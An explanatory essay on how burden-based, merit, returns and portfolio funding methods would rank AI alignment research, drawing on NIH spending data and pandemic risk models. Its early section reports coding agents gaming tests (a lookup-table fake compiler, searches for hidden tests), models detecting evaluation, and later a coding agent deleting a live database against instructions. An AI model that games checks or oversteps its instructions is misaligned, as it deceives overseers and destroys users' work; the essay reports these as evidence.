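# How public research-funding methods would rank AI alignment research

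## How public research money is divided, and what alignment research is

Governments use several methods to decide which scientific research to fund. Some funders consider how much harm a problem causes, and some rely on experts' scores of proposals. Others estimate what the research will return, or try to keep a balanced spread of investments. The choice of method changes the budget somewhat for most fields, but it can move AI alignment research from near the bottom of the list to the top.

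AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. A funder who divides money in proportion to past deaths and illness therefore has almost nothing to count, while one who multiplies the harm such a catastrophe would do by its probability can get a very large number even if the probability is small. The two funders may rank the field at opposite ends even if they hold the same beliefs about AI.

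### What alignment researchers work on

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The system attempts a task, an automated process scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Alignment researchers study how high-scoring behaviour can differ from what the developer wants, and what to do about it.

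*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example of the problem. It gave 30 large programming jobs to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Each job came with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could see and run. The researchers withheld a second set, which required nothing beyond the specification but used its features in combination, as a real user would. A program that met the specification would therefore pass both sets.

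One of the jobs was to build a C compiler, which translates code in the language C into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler that was already on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and returned the recorded output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure that picked among the agent's attempts was set up to find the highest score, so it kept the table.

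Deliberate tricks of this sort were rare in the experiment. More often, the agents built features that worked individually but failed when combined. Stronger models also showed smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had some gap. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that better models will outgrow the problem. Gui tested frontier coding models in an environment that could not leak the answers, and nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix. Some went further and searched the version-control system's raw storage, or scanned the file system for hidden tests. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that did leak answers.

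A fake compiler is easy to catch if someone has held back a second set of tests and can read the result. That may not be possible with more capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to check the oversight itself. It also lists models' ability to tell when they are being tested as a current difficulty. The Alignment Project, a research fund backed by the UK AI Security Institute and others, considers today's methods of training and control "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow".

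None of this gives a probability of catastrophe. The compiler example shows the mechanism on a small scale, where the only loss was a compiler. Estimating how often the same mechanism would lead to disaster in a system with real power and no second set of tests is a separate question, and the answer is contested.

### Why public money is at issue at all

AI companies have large research budgets and good reason to want products that work, which raises the question of why taxpayers should pay for alignment research. The usual answer is that safety knowledge is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one party can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate meets both conditions. Ocean fish stocks fail the second, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for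 the rest, and a subscription journal fails the first, because its publisher can exclude people.

Suppose a method for catching fake compilers and similar but more dangerous fakes would cost $10 million to develop. It would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies and $100 million to everyone else. The total benefit would be $120 million, twelve times the cost. But no company acting alone will pay, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. Each company also has a reason to wait for a rival to pay. Economists call this free riding, and Blomquist and colleagues expect it to hold investment in AI safety below the level best for everyone together.

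The $100 million in the example illustrates a further shortfall, which would remain even if there were only one AI company, because many of the harms fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

The argument does not apply to all safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so companies work on that problem without a subsidy. They have also put much effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Trout expects the shortfall in exploratory work, where the costs come early and competitors can copy the insight, and in work against rare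 catastrophes, which brings no dependable commercial advantage. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similarly mixed result with a formal model in which one company supplies an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value it adds.

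A company can keep a safety technique secret, in which case the knowledge is no longer available to all and is more like the subscription journal. A public funder can make publication a condition of the grant, though publication may not always be wise. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so publishing it spreads those advances too. Casper and colleagues are less concerned, and argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage.

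Another remedy besides grants is compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, which Trout proposes. It would give insurers a reason to pay for shared safety research, but Trout concedes that they would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their clients' products. Governments can also free-ride on each other, much as companies do, unless one of them has enough at stake to pay regardless. So there is a decent case for some public spending on alignment, strongest for exploratory research, but it does not establish how much governments should spend.

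### Sizing a field and choosing projects

Every research funder decides how much money a field gets and which projects within that field get it. People often treat these two decisions as one when they argue about research funding, which causes much confusion.

In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Weinberg (1964), a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, separated the question of how much to support each field, such as high-energy physics or oceanography, from the choice among the universities, government laboratories and companies that do the work. He noted that fields of science are often incommensurable, but still proposed criteria for choosing among them. As a 2003 essay in Physics Today recounts, his "internal" criteria come from within a field and are whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. His "external" criteria,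 which a field must also meet to merit society's money, come from outside the field and are technological merit, scientific merit and social merit.

Agreeing on criteria did not settle the ranking. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters*, Victor Weisskopf of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, accepted all three external criteria but disagreed with how Weinberg applied them to high-energy physics, Weisskopf's own field.

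Setting a field's budget and choosing which projects to fund within it are separate decisions. Suppose an agency sets aside $20 million for a field and receives 100 proposals for $1 million each. Expert reviewers score the proposals, and the agency funds the top 20. The agency can use the scores to choose those 20, but not to decide whether the field should have received $2 million or $200 million instead, because the reviewers didn't compare the field with others.

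### Four rules

In practice, agencies combine these rules. In *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities*, Wolinetz and Rockey explained that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, sets priorities by public health need, scientific merit, portfolio balance and budget. They added that some areas offer better returns than others. Their account includes all four rules, and it helps to consider each separately.

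Under the **burden** method, a funder gives each field money in proportion to the harm its problem causes. The method gives little guidance on which projects to pick within a field.

Health agencies usually measure the harm in deaths or in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY, by the definition in WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. The measure adds years of life lost to early death and years of healthy life lost to illness:

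DALYs = (deaths × years of life remaining at the age of death) + (years lived with illness × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. If a person dies at 40 and would otherwise have expected to live another 45 years, the death counts as 45 DALYs. A year with an illness whose weight is 0.2 counts as 0.2 DALYs, so the death counts as much as 225 such years. Ranking diseases by DALYs can give a different order from ranking them by deaths. A disease that kills 100 people with ten years left to live causes 1,000 DALYs, while one that kills 30 people with 45 years left causes 1,350.

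Burden can also mean two things. Realized burden is harm that has been counted after it occurred, usually per year. Expected burden is the harm an event would cause multiplied by its probability per year. The two are nearly the same for a common disease, since next year will look much like last year, but they can differ widely for rare events. A hazard that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in any year and would kill a million people has an expected burden of 1,000 deaths a year. Its realized burden is zero in almost every year, and there is a 95% chance that a 50-year record shows no deaths from it. A disease that kills 500 people every year would rank above this hazard on realized burden and below it on expected burden.

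Wolinetz and Rockey saw the difficulty. Current burden may not predict future burden, they wrote, and they gave the example of the harm Ebola might have done if nobody had contained the epidemic. (Containing it also kept the count of deaths low, so a funder who looked only at the count would see less reason to pay for the next containment.)

In **merit review**, experts score each proposal on its quality and promise, and the agency funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. This method is used to choose projects, and it can determine how much money each field gets only indirectly, for instance when an agency puts proposals from many fields into one competition.

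**Returns.** A funder estimates what each use of the money would achieve and funds those that would achieve the most. In principle the rule can serve both decisions, but here it is mainly used to decide how much each field gets, where a large problem may not be a good place to spend money. Wolinetz and Rockey pointed out that the same sum can bring very different gains in two areas because scientific disciplines mature at different rates. Answering Weinberg's question about whether a field is ready for exploitation requires much the same information.

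This rule depends on the marginal return, which is the benefit of the next dollar, rather than the average benefit of all the dollars so far. Suppose an older field has received $1 billion and prevents 100,000 DALYs, an average of 100 per million dollars. Its best ideas already have funding, so another million would prevent only 10. A younger field has received $10 million and prevents 500 DALYs, an average of 50 per million, but it has good proposals waiting, and another million would prevent 40. Although the older field has twice the average return, the next million would do four times as much good in the younger one. A funder should keep shifting money to the younger field until the next dollar achieves the same in both. A young field can also have the lower marginal return, because with few trained researchers it may have nothing useful to do with an extra million.

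A funder using the **portfolio** method chooses investments as a set, for balance and spread of risk, instead of ranking each one alone. The idea comes from finance, where an investor judges a share partly by what it adds to the shares already held. It is mainly a method for deciding how much money each field gets, but it can also work within a field. If ten excellent projects all rest on the same assumption, they will fail together if it is wrong, so a funder might replace a few of them with weaker proposals that rest on something else. The National Institutes of Health keeps funding research on rare diseases and basic biology partly for reasons like these, since neither would get much money if funding were based on how much illness each disease causes now.

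## The case for funding in proportion to measured harm

A funder that uses the burden method can publish its calculations. Anyone who doubts the budget can look up the figures for deaths and illness, redo the arithmetic and see where the money should have gone under that method.

Research funding can be far out of proportion to harm. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compares what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on 46 diseases in 2019 with the DALYs each disease caused among Americans. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing progressively harder, caused about 5 million DALYs and received $112 million, or $22 per DALY. HIV caused about 415,000 DALYs and received $3.0 billion, or $7,300 per DALY. If NIH had divided the same money among the 46 diseases in proportion to their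 DALYs, it would have spent about $313 per DALY, giving COPD $1.6 billion and HIV $130 million. There may be good reasons for the gap. For example, HIV research also helps people outside the United States, whom the American figures leave out. But people with COPD are entitled to hear those reasons, and nobody has to give them unless there is a rule for dividing the money.

The burden method counts a lost year of healthy life the same whoever loses it, which matters most to people whose illness has no well-organized lobby. NIH funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation, while their share of the US disease burden rose by only 4%. *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2025) traces the surge to a political decision in 2016 and reports that some researchers then mentioned Alzheimer's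 in barely related grant proposals. A funder required to follow measured burden could have refused the increase.

A funder who relies on the count also doesn't have to judge forecasts. Researchers in many fields can describe a disaster that their work might prevent, and the people best placed to describe it often work in the field that would get the money, as AI alignment researchers do. Statisticians also disagree about death counts, but those deaths have already happened, and more data can usually narrow the disagreement.

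### NIAID turns to present illness

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infections and the immune system, began moving towards this approach in 2026. For about 25 years it had organized its work under three headings: HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and everything else. In January its acting director, Taubenberger, his senior adviser, Powers, and the director of NIH, Bhattacharya, announced in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* that two aims would replace these headings: to concentrate on the infections that most affect Americans now, and on immunology, including allergies and autoimmune disease. They wrote that common infections kill or sicken tens of thousands of Americans a year and cause the greatest burden in today's patients.

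NIAID spent $1,946 million on biodefence and emerging infections in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Congressional Justification FY 2027*. This was 30% of the institute's budget and 37% of its spending on research outside its own laboratories.

Taubenberger and colleagues defended the change partly by arguing that NIAID's preparedness work had neither prevented the COVID-19 pandemic nor spared Americans one of the highest rates of excess deaths in the developed world. They also argued that nobody can accurately predict the next pandemic, so the best preparation is to get better at treating the infections people already have.

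The argument from the record is weak because preparedness research could have saved a great many lives even if it failed to stop the pandemic. Its effect should be measured against the deaths that would have occurred without it. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, told Nature that NIAID's earlier research helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines in record time, which reduced the death toll. Nature's investigation appears in Scientific American as *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Excess deaths also depend on factors outside NIAID's control, such as public-health policy, which Taubenberger and colleagues themselves place outside the institute's role.

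Their point about prediction is better, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the new approach "full of hubris" and replied that scientists know which groups of viruses are more likely to cause pandemics. NIAID's *Pandemic Preparedness Plan*, which predates the new vision, gave priority to prototype pathogens, which are well-studied members of virus families chosen so that a vaccine design that works against one can be adapted quickly for a relative. This strategy depends on a good guess about the family, which is much easier than guessing the specific virus.

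It is also unclear how much the change is based on burden. Taubenberger and colleagues gave no DALY figures and no formula. Bhattacharya has described HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness as the legacy of Anthony Fauci, the former NIAID director whom many Republicans blame for pandemic restrictions. A funder can cite burden to defend a decision it made for other reasons. Funding by burden protects against politics only if someone publishes the calculation and sticks to it.

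By late 2026 the change had affected the institute's staffing and language more than its budget. Staff were told to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. By May, officials in eight of its ten top posts had lost their positions, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*. The institute has since released a strategic plan for 2026–2030. On 16 November, NIH announced in *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026) that Powers, who wrote the January commentary with two others, would lead the institute and carry out the plan.

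The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, however, does not appear to shift money towards present illness. It would cut NIAID by 27%. Under the old headings, each of the three outside research programmes would lose about 32%, so biodefence and emerging infections would keep their 37% share. Congress may not agree to the cut. For 2026, the administration asked for $4.2 billion and Congress appropriated $6.6 billion.

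Some of the preparedness money may go to the military instead. Hull (2026) reported in *Global Health Watch* that NIH signed a ten-year agreement in September 2026 that could move a significant amount of NIAID's research funding to the Department of Defense. Under the *Interagency Agreement* between the Department of War and NIH, the military would use NIH money to develop treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging infections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIH would keep the final say on products for civilians. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reports that Democrats in Congress called this a diversion of medical research funds, and that Bhattacharya replied that all the work would serve NIH's public-health mission. If the transfers go ahead, the government will still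 be using NIAID's budget to protect against harm that has not happened, even though the institute's leaders want it to concentrate on existing harm.

### What NIH funding has followed

NIH as a whole has followed burden only loosely. Researchers have measured how loosely by fitting a line through many diseases at once. Since some diseases cause hundreds of times more harm than others, most of these studies use logarithms:

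ln(funding) = a + b × ln(DALYs)

The same equation without logarithms is funding = A × DALYs^b, where A is a constant. If b is 1, funding is proportional to burden, and a disease with twice the DALYs gets twice the money. Ballreich and colleagues estimated b at 0.546 for 2019. At that value, a disease with twice the DALYs tends to get about 46% more money, and one with ten times the DALYs about 3.5 times as much. More harmful diseases therefore tend to get less money per DALY.

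The line also fits poorly. In *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, Gillum and colleagues (2011) found that the fit had not improved after 1998, when a review requested by Congress recommended that NIH give more attention to burden in setting priorities. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, found much the same for 2017 with a different list of diseases.

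| Year of funding data | Conditions | Share of the variation in funding that DALYs explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 29 | 39% |
| 2006 (Gillum and colleagues) | 29 | 33% |
| 2017 (Nimgaonkar and colleagues) | 38 | 31% |
| 2019 (Ballreich and colleagues) | 46 | 29% |
| 1996–2019 (Carter and Gevorkian) | 26, without HIV | 13% on average |

Carter and Gevorkian got a lower figure partly because they did not use logarithms, so a few diseases with very large budgets had more influence on the result. When they put HIV back in, the relationship almost vanished. Funding can also differ widely between diseases with similar burdens. In 2019, tuberculosis and Hodgkin lymphoma each caused between 25,000 and 30,000 DALYs among Americans, but NIH spent $488 million on tuberculosis and $12 million on Hodgkin lymphoma.

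Past funding predicts present funding far better than burden does. Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease's 2008 funding alone explained 88% of the variation in 2019, with a coefficient of 0.958, so a disease with twice as much money in 2008 had almost twice as much eleven years later. Once they included past funding, burden was no longer statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against an effect of burden, because the same model included burden in both 2008 and 2019, and the two are so similar for most diseases that a regression on 46 cases can hardly separate their effects. But a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion: the correlation between changes in burden and changes in funding from 2008 to 2019 was only 0.08. The share of DALYs from drug use disorders rose by 58% and their funding by 25%, while funding for dementia research rose hugely with almost no change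 in burden.

Ballreich and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be that scientists and NIH staff have spent careers on particular diseases and have the skills and motive to defend existing budgets. A supporter of the burden method can fairly say that this shows how badly NIH needs the rule. Both methods are less appealing for a new field such as alignment. Funding based on the previous budget would start alignment near zero because it is new, as would funding based on burden, because the disaster it aims to prevent has not happened.

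### A ledger of AI harm

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the regression cannot predict funding for a hazard with no DALYs. The version without logarithms predicts zero dollars. But AI systems have already harmed people, so the realized burden of AI is above zero, though it is hard to find in the statistics.

Disease statistics have no category for AI. If a man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him, his death is counted under self-harm, and if a car kills a pedestrian while its automated system is driving, the death is counted under injuries. Ballreich and colleagues' table has rows for both but none for the technology involved. A funder using that table would fund research on suicide and road safety, which might be sensible, rather than alignment research.

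Someone could compile a separate tally of harm from individual cases. By late 2026 it would include at least four kinds of case, and alignment research is much more relevant to some than to others.

In 2018 an Uber test car under automated control killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. These crashes resulted mostly from failures of perception, design and human attention, so research on what an AI system is trying to do would have prevented few of them.

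**Suicides after conversations with chatbots.** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Other families have brought similar cases. Causation is hard to prove, since many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger. Alignment research is relevant because developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers. A chatbot that has learned to please its users may go along with a user in despair, even though its developer didn't want it to.

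**Fraud and other deliberate misuse.** Criminals use AI to clone voices and write convincing lies. Victims mostly lose money, which DALYs do not measure. In these cases the system does what its user intends, and alignment research helps to the extent that it makes models reliably refuse such requests.

**Agents that damage what they were working on.** In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to make no changes. This is the clearest alignment failure of the four, and it accounted for no DALYs.

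The total number of deaths is a guess. An auditor who required good evidence of causation might count a few dozen American deaths in all the years through late 2026. One who included every disputed suicide, and every fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system was running, might count several hundred. The exact number doesn't matter much. The table below overstates AI's yearly harm because it treats these cumulative deaths as a yearly toll. It assigns 50 DALYs to each death. The third column applies $313 per DALY, the rate that an even split of NIH's 2019 money would give. The last column uses the slope of 0.546 and a line that passes through the middle of the 2019 data (a disease with about 745,000 DALYs and $248 million).

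| AI deaths per year | DALYs | Budget at $313 per DALY | Budget on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | 1,000 | $0.3 million | $7 million |
| 100 | 5,000 | $1.6 million | $16 million |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | $16 million | $57 million |

These budgets cover research on all AI harm. If alignment research addresses a fifth of the 100 deaths in the third row, its share at the flat rate is about $300,000 a year, which might pay for one or two researchers. Better evidence about chatbots would not change these figures much. Showing that chatbots caused 1% of the American burden of self-harm would add about 19,000 DALYs and $6 million.

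The fitted line gives small problems more money than the flat rate does, but it is a poor basis for a budget. The rows for 20 and 100 deaths extrapolate it below the smallest disease in the NIH data. Because its slope is below 1, splitting a problem into smaller ones also raises the total funding. A category of 5,000 DALYs gets $16 million, but would get about $34 million if it were split into five categories of 1,000. Under strict proportionality, splitting doesn't change the total, so a funder who chose the burden method because it is hard to manipulate should use the flat rate, which gives AI alignment research almost nothing.

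### When the count comes too late

A defender of the burden method can accept this result. People are already dying of COPD, and if AI turns out to be as dangerous as some researchers fear, its measured harm will start to rise and funding will increase in response.

This defence works for a problem that grows slowly and stays treatable, but less well if the harm grows faster than research can respond. Suppose deaths caused by AI double every year, the funder uses last year's count, and research takes ten years to have an effect. By the time the research helps, the yearly toll will be about 2,000 times the count used to set its budget. The real delay could be much shorter, since a software fix can reach users in a day, but researchers must first develop any new training methods it depends on.

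A funder cannot use a count of past harm to anticipate an event that arrives all at once. Ballreich and colleagues' figures for 2019 have no row for coronaviruses, so a funder using them to plan for 2020 would have had no reason to fund coronavirus research. In 2020, with the pandemic under way, Congress added $1.5 billion to NIAID's regular budget of $5.9 billion. Adding money after the harm has begun would be useless for a catastrophe from which people could not recover, because there would be no later budget to correct.

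The NIH officials Wolinetz and Rockey acknowledged part of the problem with their example of a contained Ebola epidemic. A later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had caused 6,686 confirmed cases and 3,226 deaths by early September 2026, according to CIDRAP. A funder who considers only the diseases that Americans currently face would count almost none of that harm, and would have no reason to act on it until the virus spread to the United States.

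Success can also make research look unnecessary. Annual deaths from HIV/AIDS in the United States fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, and Nimgaonkar and colleagues credit much of the improvement to drugs that came out of heavy research spending. Spending on HIV research now looks high per DALY partly because the research worked. The low death count might justify moving some of the money elsewhere, but it is poor evidence of how many people would die if the research and treatment stopped. If alignment researchers prevented a disaster, their field would have a worse version of this problem, because there would be no earlier peak in deaths to show what they had achieved.

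How much this matters for AI depends partly on whether smaller accidents come before any catastrophe. If they do, and they become increasingly serious, even a funder who looks only at past harm will have some time to react, provided that someone records the accidents as AI harm and not just as suicides and car crashes. But a capable system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until it had the means to do great damage. The record of harm would then be nearly empty until the disaster, as it would be if there were no danger.

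## The case for counting harm that has not yet happened

A funder worried about a sudden catastrophe can estimate the deaths a hazard causes on average, including in years much worse than any on record. Insurers have to work this way, because a company that based its flood premiums only on last year's claims would go bankrupt after the first big flood. Governments do the same when they build infrastructure. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues note in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that engineers often design bridges for a wind that has a 2% chance of striking in any year, and may build the most critical levees for a flood with a 0.1% chance. A government that builds levees before such a flood has happened needs a reason to reject the same reasoning for research funding.

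### From a curve to a number of deaths

The calculation starts with an exceedance curve, which gives, for each level of harm, the probability that an event at least that bad will begin in a given year. Suppose a hazard comes in three sizes, with a 2% chance each year of an event that kills 1 million people, a 1% chance of one that kills 10 million and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 100 million. The chance of at least 1 million deaths is then 3.1%, the chance of at least 10 million is 1.1%, and the chance of 100 million is 0.1%.

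The average annual loss is the area under this curve:

average annual loss = ∫ r(s) ds

Here r(s) is the yearly probability of at least s deaths. A five-millionth death can only occur in a year when the hazard kills at least five million people, so its probability is the height of the curve at five million. Adding up the heights for the first death, the second death and so on gives the expected number of deaths a year. In the example, each of the first million deaths has a probability of 3.1%, each of the next 9 million has a probability of 1.1%, and each of the last 90 million has a probability of 0.1%. These groups contribute 31,000, 99,000 and 90,000 deaths, for a total of 220,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying each size by its own probability gives the same answer, but the curve also works for hazards that can be any size.

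The funder converts the deaths to life-years lost so that it can compare the hazard with diseases such as cancer and asthma, whose burden is measured in DALYs. At 30 years lost per death, 220,000 deaths are 6.6 million life-years.

### Two estimates for pandemics

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, used historical records going back to the 1700s to estimate that influenza pandemics kill about 720,000 people a year on average. Six pandemics in that period each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, the equivalent of 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. They put the average annual toll at 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people for severe pandemics and 0.05 for moderate ones. Together that is 0.98 per 10,000, or 720,000 deaths a year at the world's 2015 population. Severe pandemics, which are very rare, therefore account for about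 95% of the total.

For the exceedance curve they chose a formula with a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls slowly as the events get larger. With their estimate of the fatness, it is

r(s) = (1 + 3ms)^(−4/3)

where s is deaths per 10,000 people and m is 1 divided by the average. Among very large pandemics, one that is ten times as deadly is only about 20 times as rare. Many familiar curves, such as the exponential, would make it so rare that it hardly affected the average.

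Madhav and colleagues estimated a much larger number, about 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. Most of them have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. They used the kind of simulation that insurers use for hurricanes. Their model starts an outbreak somewhere in the world and draws its transmissibility and fatality rate at random from ranges that reflect past outbreaks. It then simulates the disease's spread through the world's population and along travel routes, with vaccines and other countermeasures arriving after a delay. They simulated the next year 100,000 times.

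The published points on their curve are enough for a rough check of the average. The table below gives the area of each slice, with straight lines joining the points.

| Deaths in the event | Yearly probability of at least the lower and upper figure | Area of the slice (deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 million | about 6.6% on average across the slice | 70,000 |
| 1 to 10 million | 6.3% and 4.2% | 470,000 |
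| 10 to 35 million | 4.2% and 2% | 780,000 |
| 35 to 68 million | 2% and 1% | 500,000 |
| 68 to 110 million | 1% and 0.5% | 320,000 |
| 110 to 220 million | 0.5% and 0.1% | 330,000 |

The slices add up to an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year, with a little left over for events that kill more than 220 million people. But in nine out of ten simulated years, fewer than about 1,400 people died worldwide. Only 1.4% of simulated outbreaks killed more than 50 million people, and those caused 68% of all the deaths. A decade has a roughly even chance of passing without a pandemic that kills a million people.

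The second estimate is more than three times the first. The most obvious reason is that Fan and colleagues counted only influenza, whereas in the simulations influenza causes 1.6 million of the deaths and new coronaviruses cause 890,000. The influenza figure alone is still more than double the earlier estimate, mostly because Fan and colleagues assumed less severe pandemics. They deliberately used a low estimate of the 1918 toll, 20 million deaths, even though they thought it implausible. According to the records, 14 million people died in India, which would be 70% or more of that total in a country with 18% of the world's people. Their curve roughly matches an earlier estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 would kill 21 to 33 million people today and strike every 100 to 200 years. In the simulations, a once-in-a-century pandemic kills 68 million. Madhav and colleagues also tried to include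 unreported deaths.

The two estimates are not fully independent, since Jamison co-wrote both. The larger one has had some influence on policy. In a foreword to its working-paper version, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), Fan wrote that its figures had been essential to a proposal for dividing up pandemic funding and were much higher than Fan's own estimates.

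### Are the pandemic numbers inflated?

The most detailed criticism of the estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year is *When models and reality clash* (2024), which REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds, prepared for New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19. The accuracy of this figure matters because it would be nearly twice the toll of tuberculosis, the deadliest established infectious disease, and money for pandemics may come out of programmes for such diseases.

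REPPARE's main complaint is that most of the deaths come from pandemics larger than any on record. In the published results, the average falls from 2.5 million deaths a year to about 800,000 without the simulated events that kill more than 50 million people, which is close to the estimate by Fan and colleagues. Without those that kill more than 8 million, it falls to 77,000. REPPARE is right to focus on the largest events, because the average depends heavily on them.

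But deleting everything above 50 million goes too far, because the world has had a pandemic of that size. The working paper scales past tolls up to the population of 2020, and on that basis the 1918 pandemic would have killed between 87 and 433 million people. The pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009, together with COVID-19, come to between 11 and 19 million deaths, depending mostly on how many unreported COVID-19 deaths one includes. Spread over the years from 1920 to 2022, that is 100,000 to 180,000 deaths a year. If the count starts in 1918 instead, the average is between 0.9 and 4.3 million. The second average is too high because the count starts in the worst year, and the first is too low because it leaves that year out. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often something like the 1918 pandemic happens and how many people it would kill now.

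An average built from such rare events can be as high as the toll in the worst years of the past century, though REPPARE also finds this anomalous. A 0.5% yearly chance of 200 million deaths averages a million deaths a year, although 199 years out of 200 have none. It is puzzling, however, that the working paper gives a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 less than a 1% chance per decade, while its main results imply about a 5% chance per decade of at least 110 million deaths. The first figure seems to come from a version of the simulations that includes only reported deaths. Historians' estimates for 1918 include many deaths that nobody reported at the time, so the comparison was a poor one. Outsiders can't rerun the model to check this explanation, because much of the code is proprietary.

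The argument about medicine is better. Most of the deaths in 1918 probably came from bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and doctors can now treat those with antibiotics. In the model, influenza can kill from 0.017% to 29% of the people it infects, a range based partly on surveys from 1918 and studies of the 1889 pandemic. REPPARE says the estimates take no account of medical progress. That overstates the point, because the simulations include vaccines, but Madhav and colleagues list no separate allowance for antibiotics. If modern treatment would save half of those who die in the simulations, the average falls to about 1.25 million deaths. A much larger discount would be hard to justify, because COVID-19 killed millions of people even though antibiotics were available.

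People aged 20–39 have the most simulated deaths, 710,000 a year, because there are so many of them. REPPARE misreads this as the highest death rate. Their rate is 3 per 10,000, compared with 15 per 10,000 among people over 80. Still, two thirds of the simulated deaths are among people under 60, a younger pattern than that of COVID-19 and one that looks more like the 1918 flu.

This matters more when deaths are converted into life-years. Madhav and colleagues did not do this, an omission to which REPPARE reasonably objects, but their table of deaths by age is enough for an estimate. Assigning plausible remaining years to each age group, such as 47 for people aged 20–39 and 14 for those aged 60–79, gives about 84 million life-years lost a year, or 34 per death. If modern medicine prevented three quarters of the deaths under 60 and none of the others, deaths would fall by half, but life-years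 lost would fall by two thirds, to about 29 million.

REPPARE also objects that COVID-19 may have escaped from a laboratory, while the model is meant to cover only natural outbreaks. But removing every coronavirus from the results still leaves 1.6 million deaths a year from influenza, and a funder deciding how much to spend on pandemics should presumably also care about those that start in laboratories.

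An average of several hundred thousand to 2.5 million pandemic deaths a year seems defensible. Even the low end would rank pandemics with the world's more serious infectious diseases.

### The same calculation for AI

Nothing in the method is specific to disease. Fan suggested, according to PreventionWeb's *Pandemic risk*, that policymakers could use it for other rare and devastating events, and the article gives nuclear attack as an example. For human extinction the curve is as simple as it can be. If AI has a given probability of killing everyone in a year, that is also the probability of at least one death from this cause, at least a million, and at least 8.2 billion. The curve is a flat line that stops at the size of the world's population, and the area under it is a rectangle:

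expected deaths per year = yearly probability × 8.2 billion

The table assumes that people alive today would otherwise live another 40 years on average. The probabilities are illustrative, and judging which of them is credible is a separate and harder question.

| Assumed yearly probability of extinction | Probability over a century | Expected deaths a year | Expected life-years lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
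| 0.001% | 0.1% | 82,000 | 3.3 million |
| 0.01% | 1% | 820,000 | 33 million |
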